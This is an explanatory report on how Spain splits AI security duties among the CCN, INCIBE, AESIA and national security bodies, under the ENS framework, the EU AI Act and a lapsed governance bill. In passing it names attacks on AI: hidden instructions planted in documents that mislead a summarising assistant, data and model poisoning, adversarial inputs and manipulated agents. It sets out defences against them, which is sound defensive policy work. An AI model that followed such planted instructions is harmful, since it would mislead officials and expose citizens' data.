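# Spain's National Cryptologic Centre (CCN) and the division of responsibility for AI security

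## The agencies and the strategies that divide the work

Spain's National Cryptologic Centre (Centro Criptológico Nacional, CCN) protects government information systems. It is part of the country's intelligence service, the National Intelligence Centre (Centro Nacional de Inteligencia, CNI), which comes under the Ministry of Defence. The CCN's name comes from its original work on ciphers, but most of its public work today is ordinary computer security. It helps public bodies that come under attack, writes the technical guides they use, and certifies products.

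AI complicates this work. Attackers can break into an AI system as they can any other software, but they can also tamper with the data from which a model learns, or craft an input that makes the model misbehave. No single Spanish body is responsible for all of this. The CCN protects the public sector. The National Cybersecurity Institute (Instituto Nacional de Ciberseguridad, INCIBE) helps citizens and businesses. The Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial, AESIA) supervises AI systems, mainly for the harm they may do to people. The division is harder to follow because Spanish uses one word, *seguridad*, for both security (keeping attackers out) and safety (keeping a system from doing damage), and official texts on AI shift between the two meanings.

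Laws and royal decrees create the bodies and give them their powers. Strategies and plans set priorities and allocate money, but they cannot give an agency the power to impose fines.

### The CCN inside the intelligence service

The CCN's legal basis is Law 11/2002, which regulates the CNI and makes it responsible for coordinating the public bodies that use ciphers and for the security of information technology in that field. Royal Decree 421/2004 sets out the CCN's functions. The CCN shares the CNI's resources, procedures and rules, and the director of the CNI, who has the rank of secretary of state, also directs the CCN, so it is not independent in the way a data protection authority is. Although the CCN publishes a great deal of advice, Law 11/2002 classifies the CNI's activities, internal organisation and means as secret.

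Three of the CCN's functions matter for AI. Its response team, CCN-CERT, has helped public bodies detect and contain attacks since 2006. The CCN also publishes a long series of technical guides, CCN-STIC, on how administrations should configure and protect their systems. Its certification body checks whether products meet defined security criteria before the administration relies on them.

Under the 2004 decree, the CCN draws up standards, instructions, guides and recommendations for the administration's systems. Most of their practical force comes from the National Security Framework (Esquema Nacional de Seguridad, ENS), a separate royal decree that obliges public bodies and their suppliers to protect their systems and relies on the CCN for technical detail. The CCN cannot fine a ministry that ignores its guides. It does monitor compliance with the rules on classified information within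 its field, which is the closest it comes to being an inspectorate.

### INCIBE, a company with no public authority

INCIBE began in 2006 as a technology institute in the city of León and took its present name in 2014. It belongs to the Ministry for Digital Transformation and the Civil Service (the digital ministry). It is a state-owned company, and Law 40/2015, the general law on the public sector, bars such companies from exercising public authority unless another law makes an exception. INCIBE therefore does not regulate, inspect or fine, but it can advise, train, fund research and help victims of attacks through its response team, INCIBE-CERT.

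Royal Decree-law 12/2018, which brought the first EU directive on network security into Spanish law, divides incident response between CCN-CERT and INCIBE-CERT according to who was attacked, whether or not AI is involved. If someone breaks into a chatbot run by a ministry, the case goes to CCN-CERT, but if a retailer runs the same chatbot, it goes to INCIBE-CERT.

### AESIA and its statute

AESIA is the youngest of the three and the only one whose founding text is about AI. Parliament authorised it in two laws, the 2022 budget and the start-up law of December 2022. The government approved its statute in August 2023 through *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto*, published in the official gazette (BOE, 2023). The EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use, was still a proposal, but according to the decree's preamble, Spain wanted an agency ready for the coming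 duties. In the meantime, AESIA was to provide voluntary supervision through quality seals.

The agency has its seat in A Coruña, its own legal personality and management autonomy. That autonomy is limited because the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, a political appointee in the parent ministry, is automatically the agency's president and proposes its director to the governing council. The parent ministry in 2023 was Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation. After a reorganisation, it is now the digital ministry, which owns INCIBE.

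AESIA's statute allows it to adopt the internal rules it needs to function and to issue administrative decisions, but does not make it a general rule-maker for the AI industry. It can inspect, verify and impose sanctions only to the extent that European law gives it those functions. A bill that would have designated Spain's authorities under the EU AI Act and set the penalties lapsed in October 2026. AESIA may also set up a voluntary certification scheme for private bodies, which would certify responsible design. The CCN's certificates are narrower and cover only a product's resistance to attack.

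Under the article on its purpose, the agency exists to reduce the risks that the misuse of AI systems poses to people's integrity, privacy, equal treatment and other fundamental rights. Stealing a model or poisoning its data does not clearly belong on that list unless somebody's rights suffer as a result.

Under the same article, AESIA's functions do not affect those of the health ministry and the medicines agency over medical products, or those of the labour ministry and its inspectorate over working conditions. The article has no matching clause for cybersecurity. The statute covers defence separately, in its fourth additional provision, under which AESIA and "the bodies with responsibility for artificial intelligence" in the Ministry of Defence are to set up permanent channels for cooperating and coordinating their activities. The provision sets no deadline or form for this cooperation.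 It could cover the CCN, which comes under that ministry, but does not name it. Whether the CCN counts as a body "with responsibility for artificial intelligence" is open to argument, because its remit is the security of information systems, of which AI is one kind.

A year later, AESIA described its job more broadly. Its *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación* (2024) lists among the agency's functions precautionary measures during penalty proceedings and the creation of an *instituto de seguridad de la inteligencia artificial*. The institute would study the technical, systemic and ethical risks of AI and coordinate with its counterparts abroad, so "AI safety institute" is the right translation. Technical risks can include vulnerability to attack, which is where AESIA's ambitions come closest to the CCN's expertise. The plan does not extend AESIA's powers, which are still limited by its statute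 and the laws behind it.

### Who coordinates, and what the 2019 strategy assigns

The National Security Council, a cabinet committee that assists the prime minister, sits above these bodies. The National Security Department (Departamento de Seguridad Nacional, DSN), in the prime minister's office, is the council's technical secretariat and permanent working body. A specialised committee under the council, the National Cybersecurity Council, has existed since 2014. When the government set it up, it made the director of the CNI, who also heads the CCN, its chair. This gives the CCN more influence over national coordination than its modest formal powers would suggest.

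The document that describes this machinery is the National Cybersecurity Strategy of 2019, published as *Orden PCI/487/2019, de 26 de abril*, in the BOE (2019). It gives each coordinating body a job:

- The National Security Council directs policy and, through the DSN, acts as the single contact point for cooperation with other EU countries.
- The National Cybersecurity Council strengthens coordination among administrations and with the private sector, assesses threats, works through possible crises and keeps the response plans up to date.
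- The Permanent Commission on Cybersecurity, which the DSN chairs, brings together the members of that council with operational responsibilities and advises it on the technical side of threats.
- A National Cybersecurity Forum, new in 2019, brings in companies, universities and civil society.

There is also a Situation Committee, supported by the DSN, which serves the whole national security system when a crisis overwhelms the usual mechanisms. None of these bodies regulates or fines companies.

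The strategy does not mention the CCN or INCIBE by name, and AESIA did not yet exist when it was written. The final component of the system is the competent public authorities and the national reference CSIRTs (computer security incident response teams) "set out in the national legal framework", which leads back to the royal decree-law of 2018.

Many of the 65 measures still match the work of a particular body. The CCN's field covers full implementation of the National Security Framework, catalogues of certified products for public purchasing, and closer monitoring of systems that hold classified information. INCIBE's regular work includes an accessible public cybersecurity service for citizens and the private sector, help for small firms and the self-employed, and awareness campaigns. This match is an inference from their mandates, however, and neither body could cite the strategy to support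 its claim in a dispute over responsibilities.

The 2019 text lists AI, with robotics, big data and blockchain, among technologies that have already arrived, but none of its 65 measures deals with AI. This is unsurprising for a document from April 2019, but it means that Spain's cybersecurity strategy does not specify who should secure AI systems.

A replacement has been in preparation since 24 April 2025, when the National Security Council approved the procedure published in *Orden PJC/522/2025, de 23 de mayo* (BOE, 2025). The reasons include the growth in attacks on public bodies and critical infrastructure, NIS2 (the 2022 EU directive that sets cybersecurity duties for essential and important entities), and AI, which the council's agreement treats as both a possible threat to cybersecurity and a possible strength.

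To draft the strategy, the National Cybersecurity Council sets up a technical working group, open to all ministries and agencies that it approves. The group writes the drafts, and the DSN may consult independent experts on them. The regional governments then see the final draft and may propose changes, before the text goes to the National Cybersecurity Council for agreement and then to the National Security Council for approval. Drafting therefore runs through a committee with close ties to the CNI. The draft cybersecurity law of January 2025 would add a new National Cybersecurity Centre with a role in shaping the strategy, but Spain had not transposed NIS2 as of mid-2026.

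The procedure sets no deadline, and there is no sign of an adopted strategy as of December 2026. Europa Press, in *Seguridad Nacional alerta de la "amenaza" de las guerras híbridas* (2026), reported on 17 September that National Security was already updating its strategy, which could just as easily mean the broader National Security Strategy of 2021 as the cybersecurity strategy. The AI governance bill lapsed when parliament was dissolved in October, but the draft strategy did not, because the National Security Council can approve it without a parliamentary vote. Until an approved text appears, it is safest to assume that the 2019 strategy still applies.

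### The money of 2025

While the strategy waited, the government spent. On 6 May 2025 the cabinet approved a package of €1,157 million for cybersecurity and cyberdefence, to supplement the National Cybersecurity Plan of 2022. Among the reasons in *Orden PJC/448/2025, de 6 de mayo*, in the BOE (2025) is that AI lets attackers make their attacks more elaborate and more personal. A month later the cabinet corrected the agreement and moved €10 million from the state's digital administration agency to the justice system. The amended budget is in *Orden PJC/611/2025, de 13 de junio*, in the BOE (2025):

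| Body | Euros | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CNI-CCN | 381,049,445 | 32.93% |
| Ministry of Defence / Joint Cyberspace Command | 318,000,000 | 27.48% |
| Ministry of the Interior | 189,000,000 | 16.34% |
| State Agency for Digital Administration | 168,065,472 | 14.53% |
| Red.es (a public body for digitalisation) | 43,873,006 | 3.79% |
| Secretariat of State for Telecommunications | 33,082,573 | 2.86% |
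| National Security Department | 13,929,504 | 1.20% |
| Secretariat of State for Justice | 10,000,000 | 0.86% |

The CNI-CCN has the largest budget line, and the defence side takes about 60% of the money. INCIBE has no line of its own, though it is one of the bodies that carry out the plan. *El Gobierno aprueba un refuerzo de las capacidades de España en ciberseguridad* (2025), a press release from the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, includes INCIBE in the ministry's share, which was then 22% and fell to about 21% after the June correction. But the ministry's three budget lines add up exactly to its total of €245 million, so any money for INCIBE must pass through one of them, and these documents do not give the amount. AESIA has no budget line and is not an executing body.

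The press release describes the package as a whole, which covers a security operations centre for 5G networks, stronger shared services for the administration, automated audits of public services exposed to the internet, better early warning, and research with universities. AI is included as a tool, with "advanced techniques" to be added to the systems that detect attacks. The €381 million is therefore not specifically for AI security. Neither the agreement nor the press release breaks down the CCN's share by project, so it is unknown how much of it will protect the AI systems that public bodies use.

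The digital ministry directs the plan through the State Agency for Digital Administration, which meets weekly with each executing body and collects monthly figures on spending, contracts and progress. On paper, the intelligence service therefore accounts for its share of the money to a civilian agency that received less than half as much.

### The AI strategies of 2020 and 2024

Spain published its first National AI Strategy in 2020 and paid for it largely with EU recovery funds. According to AESIA's summary, it aimed to reform the economy and society, and it planned an ethical and legal framework and an advisory mechanism to analyse and verify that AI was safe and trustworthy. By the time of the second strategy, AESIA existed and the EU had agreed its AI regulation. The *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial 2024* (2024), from the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función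 Pública, describes itself as reinforcing and accelerating the first. It has eight "levers", including supercomputers, Spanish language models and skills, and the last two concern cybersecurity and AESIA.

Lever 7, on cybersecurity, contains two initiatives. The first is a cybersecurity law to organise national governance and incident response. It was due for approval by the end of 2024, but the draft came out only in January 2025. The second, led mainly by INCIBE, is support for Spanish companies that combine AI and cybersecurity. The strategy lists about €12 million of INCIBE investment in that combination and a further €48 million for cybersecurity and AI programmes in INCIBE's fourth round of innovative public procurement, in which the state pays for the development of products that do not yet exist. The initiative also includes university chairs and joint research projects. The strategy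 presents both sums as money that INCIBE had already mobilised or set aside, so they are weak evidence of a new commitment. INCIBE's role here is to fund industry's development of better security products, some of which use AI, and it gains no authority over anyone's AI system.

Lever 8 gives AESIA a much longer list. Under its three initiatives the agency is to:

- become a "Think & Do Tank" that runs public debates on the limits of AI, studies the most advanced models and works with the British and American AI safety institutes;
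- act as market surveillance authority (the national inspector of AI systems under the EU AI Act) and as single contact point, and coordinate the authorities for particular sectors;
- run regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under supervision, and oversee tests in real conditions;
- validate the transparency and reliability of systems built on ALIA, the state's family of language models, and of specialised models for public bodies;
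- represent Spain on the European AI Board and in international forums.

The strategy set the end of 2024 as the date by which AESIA was to be operational. It could only announce the agency's future supervisory role, because designating a supervisor and introducing penalties required legislation.

Only the fourth item affects the CCN's work. Under lever 5, on AI in the public sector, AESIA reviews the conformity of models that central government develops for its own use. Those models run on systems that the National Security Framework already covers, and the CCN provides guidance for that framework. A language model in a ministry could therefore face one review for trustworthiness and a separate set of security requirements. The strategy does not explain how the two fit together, and levers 5, 7 and 8 do not mention the CCN. The strategy comes closest to AI security in the strict sense with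 a remark in lever 8 that AI systems need protection against "possible threats and vulnerabilities", but the remark is in the chapter about AESIA and gives no task to the CCN, the country's main technical authority on the subject.

This omission does not change the CCN's mandate, which is set by law, but it leaves agencies under different ministries to work out the practical boundary between them. The strategy covered two years, and most of its targets were due by the end of 2025. It appears to be the latest national AI strategy. If so, Spain has an expired AI plan and a cybersecurity strategy that predates the current generation of models.

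| Body | Parent | Whom it protects | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCN | CNI, Ministry of Defence | Public bodies; classified information | Responds to incidents, writes technical guidance, certifies products; cannot fine |
| INCIBE | Digital ministry | Citizens and businesses | Helps, trains and funds; cannot regulate, inspect or fine |
| AESIA | Digital ministry | People whom AI systems may harm | Supervises, inspects and sanctions as far as EU and national law allow; makes internal rules only |
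| DSN and National Cybersecurity Council | Prime minister's office; National Security Council | The state as a whole | Coordinate, assess threats and prepare strategy; cannot regulate or fine |

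## How the CCN sets security requirements for AI in public bodies

The CCN influences AI in government mainly through the National Security Framework (ENS). The current version, Royal Decree 311/2022 (BOE, 2022), replaced a 2010 decree. It binds the whole public sector, from ministries to town halls, and also covers systems that handle classified information, which may need extra measures.

Private companies come under the framework when they supply services or solutions that a public body needs to exercise its powers. The company must have a security policy that its top management has approved, and the tender documents must state what proof of compliance it has to provide, such as a certificate of conformity. If the risk analysis shows that it is necessary, the same requirement applies to the company's suppliers. The public body remains ultimately responsible, even if it outsources the whole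 service.

### From rating to audit

Each public body rates its own systems. The official responsible for the information or the service estimates how much harm a security incident would do on five dimensions:

- confidentiality: only authorised people see the data;
- integrity: nobody alters the data without permission;
- traceability: the body can establish who did what;
- authenticity: users and data are what they claim to be;
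- availability: authorised users have access when they need it.

Limited harm gets a low rating, serious harm a medium rating, and very serious harm a high rating. Harm to an individual is limited if it is annoying but easy to repair, serious if it is significant and hard to repair, and very serious if it is grave and may be impossible to repair.

The highest of the five ratings sets the category of the whole system as basic, medium or high. The category determines how much of Annex II applies, although some measures depend on the rating of only one dimension. The annex contains 73 measures, many with optional or compulsory reinforcements.

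| Requirement | Basic | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Informal, in plain language | Semi-formal, with a basic catalogue of threats | Formal, with a recognised mathematical basis |
| Security products from third parties | No catalogue requirement | From the CCN's catalogue or, if it has none, certified | As for medium |
| Third-party cloud services | Conform to the framework or to a CCN guide | Also certified under a method that the CCN's certification body recognises | Also configured according to a CCN guide |
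| Cryptography | Protected keys | Also algorithms that the CCN has authorised | As for medium |
| Check | Self-assessment | Certification audit | Certification audit |

These measures are minimums. The security officer can add to them, or replace one with another if a written justification shows that the protection is at least as good.

Medium and high systems need an audit at least every two years, and an extra one after any substantial change that could affect the required measures. Some public bodies have their own auditors, such as the Ministry of Defence's IT centre, which the CCN (2026) has certified as technically able to carry out these audits. The auditor's report goes to the system manager and the security manager, and the CCN can ask to see it. If the auditor finds serious faults in a high system, the system manager may suspend the service until they are fixed. The decree leaves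 that decision to the body that runs the system, not the CCN.

### Which CCN documents are binding

Under the decree's second additional provision, the CCN can issue CCN-STIC guides without anyone else's approval, but these are advisory. Technical security instructions are compulsory. The CCN can initiate one, but a committee on electronic administration has to propose it and the digital minister has to approve it.

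In practice the guides carry more weight than ordinary advice. Under the same provision, auditors use them among their reference documents, particularly the 800 series, which explains how to apply the framework. Some measures in Annex II also refer directly to a guide. For example, a company that provides cloud services to public bodies must meet the security measures "defined in the CCN-STIC guides" for its type of service. The royal decree creates this obligation, but the CCN writes the measures and can revise them. AESIA's cybersecurity guide for AI systems has no comparable legal backing and is expressly non-binding.

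### How AI comes under the framework

Although none of its 73 measures is specifically about AI, the framework applies to AI because it defines an information system broadly, as any device or group of devices that uses a program to process digital data automatically, together with the data. A language model on a ministry's servers fits that definition, as do the prompts and documents officials give it.

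Several measures also suit AI well despite their age. The body must give each user or process with access to a system its own identifier and only the minimum permissions. That is a sensible rule for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks by themselves. Another measure is to validate input, output and intermediate data, which helps against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. A third is to limit the number of queries and monitor their frequency to prevent data mining. The same limits would slow down someone who tried to copy a model by querying it thousands of times.

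The validation and query measures are compulsory only in the high category, as is the measure on supply-chain attacks, which would cover a poisoned model or dataset. A medium-category system can therefore pass its audit without them. The risk analysis is supposed to catch such gaps, but it depends on the analyst knowing how people attack AI.

The Spanish Data Protection Agency (Agencia Española de Protección de Datos, AEPD) already applies the ENS to generative AI. Under its *Resumen básico de obligaciones y recomendaciones para la gestión de IAG* (January 2026), its teams must rate generative AI systems under the ENS and apply the controls for the resulting level. Contracts with suppliers must require compliance with the ENS, the EU AI Act and data protection law, and must forbid the supplier to reuse the agency's data. The agency also wants an inventory of its AI systems and bans staff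 from using any not on it. These rules bind only the AEPD's own offices, but they show that an independent authority with its own expertise found the framework usable for generative AI and added rules on data reuse and staff behaviour.

### Certified products and the CCN's catalogue

The CCN's certification body, which operates under a 2007 order published in the BOE (2007), decides which security functions a product must have and how thoroughly a separate laboratory must test them. In January 2026, for instance, the CCN certified a security key from the Swedish manufacturer Yubico based on a report by jtsec, a private laboratory (*Resolución 1A0/38045/2026, de 26 de enero, del Centro Criptológico Nacional*, 2026).

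The two main evaluation methods are Common Criteria, an international standard, and LINCE, the CCN's own lighter method for products in systems at the low and medium levels. LINCE concentrates on looking for vulnerabilities and trying to break into the product. According to jtsec's *CCN has published LINCE methodology for evaluation of IT products*, a LINCE evaluation takes 25 person-days over eight weeks. The national accreditation body, ENAC, announced in *JTSEC, first accredited laboratory to assess ICT product safety* that jtsec was the first laboratory it had accredited for this method.

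Manufacturers choose which functions the laboratory tests, so a certificate alone gives a buyer little information. The CCN's *¿Qué diferencias existen entre la certificación, cualificación y aprobación?* (2025) therefore distinguishes certified products from qualified ones, whose certification covers the functions that the CCN requires for that type of product. Approved products are for classified information. Security components for medium- and high-category systems must come from the CCN's catalogue, CPSTIC, which lists qualified and approved products.

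The CCN has also developed a methodology for evaluating the security of products that contain AI, which it announced in CCN-CERT's *El Centro Criptológico Nacional desarrolla una metodología de evaluación de seguridad*. It is unclear when the CCN began to apply the methodology, which attacks it covers and which laboratories may use it. If evaluations follow the usual pattern, an accredited laboratory will do the testing and the CCN will decide on the result.

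Even a demanding method would cover only part of the market, because the catalogue requirement applies only to products that belong to a system's security architecture and others that particular measures mention. These include an intrusion detector that uses AI, but generally not a chatbot that drafts letters, so a ministry can buy such a chatbot even if no laboratory has tested it by attacking it.

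### What BP/36 recommends against offensive AI

The CCN's most recent guidance on AI concerns attackers who use it. CCN-CERT published the good-practice guide BP/36 on 24 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cryptologic Centre adopted good practices against the offensive AI model* (2026). BP/36 argues that AI has mostly made known attacks faster and cheaper. The time between the discovery of a weakness and its use by attackers is approaching zero, so defenders who work on a yearly schedule will act too late.

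*Offensive AI forces companies to rethink continuous security*, a summary by the hosting company Stackscale, sets out the guide's defensive advice. Organisations should first fix the weaknesses that attackers are exploiting or are likely to exploit, especially on important systems, rather than rely on a general severity score. They should test their defences all year round, isolate backups from the main system, and have staff practise restoring them. For emergencies, the guide recommends procedures that managers have authorised in advance, so technicians can cut off a machine or cancel a password without waiting for a meeting.

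BP/36 also covers the AI agents that an organisation runs itself. An agent that can open files, change settings or call other programs is in effect a user with permissions, and an attacker who manipulates it gains those permissions. Each agent should have:

- its own identity and the fewest permissions that its task allows;
- checks on what goes into it and what comes out;
- a full record of its actions;
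- human supervision of critical actions, and a switch that stops it if it behaves abnormally.

This goes well beyond the framework. The decree calls for continuous monitoring, but its formal audit comes every two years, and it requires penetration tests only for high-category systems. BP/36 is a good-practice guide outside the CCN-STIC series, so auditors also have less reason to ask about it. Public bodies may not have long to catch up. The police and intelligence specialists interviewed in October for *Puede colapsar las defensas* (del Castillo, 2026) expect the next 12 to 18 months to be decisive.

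### A ministry buys an assistant

Suppose a ministry wants a generative assistant to summarise citizens' benefit applications and draft replies. The supplier runs the model in its own cloud.

The ministry begins with the security policy required by the decree, which names the people who make the decisions. The Ministerio de Ciencia, Innovación y Universidades' *Orden CNU/1383/2025, de 1 de diciembre* (2025) is a recent example. It sets up a security committee under the head of the IT division. The committee holds one ordinary meeting a year and extra ones for reasons such as a serious incident. The order lists 17 sets of rules as its main legal basis, including NIS2 and the law on official secrets, but not the EU AI Act.

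The officials responsible for the files and for the service then rate the assistant. A plausible result would be:

| Dimension | What could go wrong | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The assistant reveals one applicant's income or health data to another | Medium |
| Integrity | An applicant hides instructions in a document and the summary misleads the official | Medium |
| Traceability | The ministry cannot establish who opened a file through the assistant | Medium |
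| Authenticity | Someone uses an official's account to question the assistant | Medium |
| Availability | The service fails for a day and staff read the files themselves | Low |

The security officer therefore places the system in the medium category. If the files belonged to victims of violence whose addresses must stay secret, a leak could do irreparable harm, and the confidentiality rating alone would put the system in the high category. Because the files contain personal data, the ministry also needs a risk analysis under data protection law and perhaps an impact assessment. If these lead to stricter measures than the ENS, the stricter measures apply.

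At the contract stage, the supplier must show that its systems conform to the framework, and its cloud service needs a certificate under a method that the CCN's certification body recognises. The contract must also define an acceptable level of service and the consequences of falling short. The supplier normally has to name a contact for security matters. If the model comes from another company, the risk analysis determines how far the requirements extend along the supply chain. A careful ministry would copy the AEPD's ban on data reuse and keep an official in charge of each reply. The second measure is in line with the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Guía para la adopción ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), the government's November guide for public administrations, under which a person always makes the final administrative decision.

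At the medium level the ministry must keep and review logs and use encryption that the CCN has authorised. It does not have to apply the measure on validating input and output, although hidden instructions are the most obvious way to attack this system. The security officer can and should add that measure. The officer then signs the statement of applicability, which lists the chosen measures.

An auditor checks the system against that list, and the ministry publishes the certificate on its website. The next ordinary audit is due within two years, but the supplier may replace the model several times before then. The general rule on substantial changes does not settle whether a new model requires an extra audit. It probably does not if the new version only writes better summaries, but it probably does if the assistant gains permission to edit the files or send the replies itself, because it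 would then need different access controls.

### Encryption after the December warnings

Post-quantum migration means replacing vulnerable ciphers with ones that should resist quantum computers. It has become more pressing because US warnings that AI could break current encryption have accelerated Spain's plans to renew the digital security of its administrations, according to El Plural's *España ante la amenaza de la IA* (2026), published on 5 December. By that date, there was no sign that the CCN had responded to the warnings with a new timetable, a list of ciphers to abandon or any other statement.

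Medium and high systems must use algorithms and parameters that the CCN has authorised. The CCN could therefore make those systems stop using a cipher by withdrawing its authorisation, without a new law. This is its most direct power over public bodies, but it does not extend to basic systems, for which the requirement is not compulsory.

Migrating to post-quantum ciphers may also solve only part of the problem. These ciphers protect against quantum computers, but an AI that finds new mathematical weaknesses could find them in these ciphers too. Public bodies would then need to be able to change ciphers quickly, whichever ones they choose now.

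### The limits of the framework

The decree has no chapter on penalties. A ministry that ignores the framework risks only a bad audit report, difficult questions from the CCN and the consequences of an attack. Suppliers have more to lose, because a company without the right certificate can miss out on a contract. The framework may therefore put more pressure on the companies that sell AI to the state than on the public bodies that use it.

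Compliance is likely to be weakest in small public bodies. A town hall with a basic system needs only a self-assessment, which the people who run the system may carry out themselves. To ease the burden, municipalities can share a security policy drawn up by their province or district, and the CCN can approve a reduced set of measures for a particular type of body. The CCN has also written a cybersecurity handbook with the federation of Spanish municipalities. But small bodies face no smaller a threat. *Las entidades locales frente al reto de la ciberseguridad* describes daily attacks on public administrations and identifies better AI tools as a major reason the attacks are increasing.

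The ENS applies to private AI only under public contracts. It does not cover a bank's chatbot, even if the bank's customers are citizens, or a consumer chatbot into which a civil servant pastes a file without permission. In the second case, the ministry has broken its own security rules, but the company that runs the chatbot has no contract with the ministry and so has no obligations to it under the ENS.

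## Who enforces the EU AI Act in Spain

Unlike the ENS, the EU AI Act covers private-sector AI even without a public contract. Because it is a regulation, it applies in Spain without a Spanish law. But each member state must name at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that check high-risk systems before they go on sale, and at least one market surveillance authority, which inspects the systems themselves. It must also set penalties. The deadline was August 2025, and Spain still has no law that does this.

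Spain shares enforcement with the European Commission, which supervises general-purpose models, such as the ones behind most chatbots. Developers of the most powerful models must protect the models and the infrastructure they run on. If someone stole one of these models from a Spanish data centre, the Commission would decide whether the developer had broken the AI Act.

### What Article 15 requires

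The Act's main security rule is Article 15, which applies only to high-risk systems. Most of these are systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, border control and decisions on public benefits. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk.

A high-risk system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout its life. It must also resist outsiders who exploit its vulnerabilities to change its use, output or performance. The cybersecurity guide from AESIA (2025) reproduces the article, which lists five kinds of attack or weakness specific to AI:

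- data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data;
- model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with pre-trained components that the developer builds on;
- adversarial examples, or model evasion, which are inputs designed to make the model err;
- attacks on confidentiality, for instance to recover personal data from the training set;
- flaws in the model that an attacker can exploit.

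Developers must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to these attacks. The article requires protection that suits the circumstances and the risks but sets no specific threshold, so an inspector needs either detailed technical standards or considerable expertise. The EU's harmonised standards were still awaiting approval when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025.

Article 15 is more specific about AI than the ENS, but the ENS covers far more government systems. For example, a ministry chatbot that gives office opening hours falls under the ENS but is very unlikely to be high-risk.

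The benefits assistant from the previous section is harder to classify. AI that authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits is high-risk, but a system that only prepares material for an official may not be, unless it profiles people. If the assistant began to score applicants, its supplier would have to meet Article 15 as well as the ENS.

### Defence and national security

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This holds whether the user is a public body or a private contractor. A model that the CNI uses only to analyse intercepted messages is therefore outside the Act. AESIA could not inspect it, and Article 15 would not apply.

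The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not its owner. If the CNI lent the same model to the police for ordinary criminal investigations, the Act would cover that use. A commercial product sold to both the CNI and a bank has to comply with the Act when the bank uses it. It is debatable whether the Act covers an internal tool that ranks applicants for jobs at the CNI, because recruitment is a listed high-risk use but the staff work on national security.

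The CCN's tools for detecting attacks on ministries are also hard to classify, because protecting a benefits office from ransomware is not obviously an exclusively national security purpose. The question may matter little in practice, since the Act does not list cybersecurity as a high-risk use, and under its recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components of critical infrastructure.

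AI systems excluded from the Act still need protection. For the CNI's own AI, the remaining safeguards are the ENS and the rules on classified information, under which the CCN, itself part of the CNI, checks the CNI's systems.

### How the bill divided supervision

The government set out its plan for enforcing the Act in an AI governance bill, the *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026), which appeared in June. Article 4 of the bill named the notifying authority, and Article 5 named the market surveillance authorities. A separate provision added elections to AESIA's responsibilities.

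| Authority | Responsibility under the bill |
|---|---|
| Directorate-General for AI, in the digital ministry | Notifying authority for the uses in Annex III |
| AESIA | Bans on harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring and reading emotions at work or school; critical infrastructure, education, employment, most essential services, radio equipment, elections; transparency duties; anything not assigned to another body |
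| AEPD and regional data protection authorities | Bans on scraping faces from the internet and on sorting people by sensitive traits through biometrics; most other biometric systems; migration, asylum and borders |
| General Council of the Judiciary | Bans on predicting crime from profiling alone and on most live biometric identification by police; law enforcement and the courts |
| Bank of Spain and the securities regulator, CNMV | Credit scoring by the firms they supervise |
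| Directorate-General for Insurance and Pension Funds | Pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance |
| Existing product authorities | High-risk AI in most of the products they already supervise |

The Directorate-General would have relied on ENAC, the national accreditation body, to evaluate the organisations that check high-risk systems. AESIA would have been the default supervisor and Spain's single contact point for the EU. If a product authority lacked the money, staff or equipment to supervise AI, AESIA would have taken over until that authority was ready.

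Anyone could have submitted a complaint through a single contact point at AESIA, which would have had ten working days to forward it to the right authority. AESIA would also have chaired a joint commission to coordinate the supervisors, but the commission's decisions would not have bound the judiciary's council or independent authorities such as the AEPD.

None of these designations includes the CCN, and the rest of the bill does not mention it either. The bill does give security bodies a part, but they belong to the Ministry of the Interior:

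- The Secretariat of State for Security would join the commission's discussions on public security, terrorism, organised crime or the protection of critical infrastructure.
- AESIA would need a report from the National Centre for the Protection of Critical Infrastructure before taking provisional measures against an AI system in that field, such as switching it off.
- The Secretariat of State and AESIA would jointly run a national register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, which the Act keeps out of the EU's register.

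The rules on classified matters would apply to the register, and a later royal decree was to settle the details. That decree could have given the CCN access or a technical task, but the final provision did not require it to. If an AI system that balances a power grid had a serious weakness, AESIA would have been the supervisor and the Interior Ministry its security partner. The CCN could have offered advice, but AESIA would have had no duty to ask for it.

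The CCN's field does appear in the exemptions from an inventory of the AI that central government uses in its administrative procedures. Public bodies would not have had to report systems for defence or national security, or any system "directly or indirectly" related to the cybersecurity of the state's systems. This would have kept the AI in the CCN's defensive tools off the list. The exemption is sensible because an inventory of defences would help attackers, but a broad reading could also have covered AI only remotely connected to security.

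### The case for many supervisors

In the preamble, the government defended the decentralised model by arguing that AI systems are too varied and complex for one authority to have the necessary expertise. The Act also limited the government's choice. Under the Act, existing authorities normally supervise AI in regulated products, and financial supervisors have a special role. Authorities that supervise AI used in law enforcement, border management and justice must satisfy particular conditions of independence, which AESIA would struggle to meet while a secretary of state is its president.

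The bill also gave the government six months from the law's entry into force to propose rules that would make AESIA fully independent. The agency would take no instructions from any public or private body, and its directors would have fixed terms and could be dismissed only on limited grounds. AESIA's role in elections would have begun only when those rules took effect.

The bill's division of supervision had disadvantages. A bank could answer to the Bank of Spain for its credit scoring, AESIA for its recruitment software and the AEPD for a system that identifies people by their faces. Each authority would have to judge whether the system it supervised resisted poisoning and adversarial inputs, although only AESIA has AI as its main subject. The bill let AESIA give the others technical help, through formal agreements where necessary. An authority whose decision affected another's field would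 have had to ask the other for a report, due within ten working days. The CCN would not have had the right to be consulted in this way, because it was not a supervisor.

ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reported that the bill worried the top data protection authority. That worry, like political criticism of the bill, was not necessarily an objection to having many supervisors.

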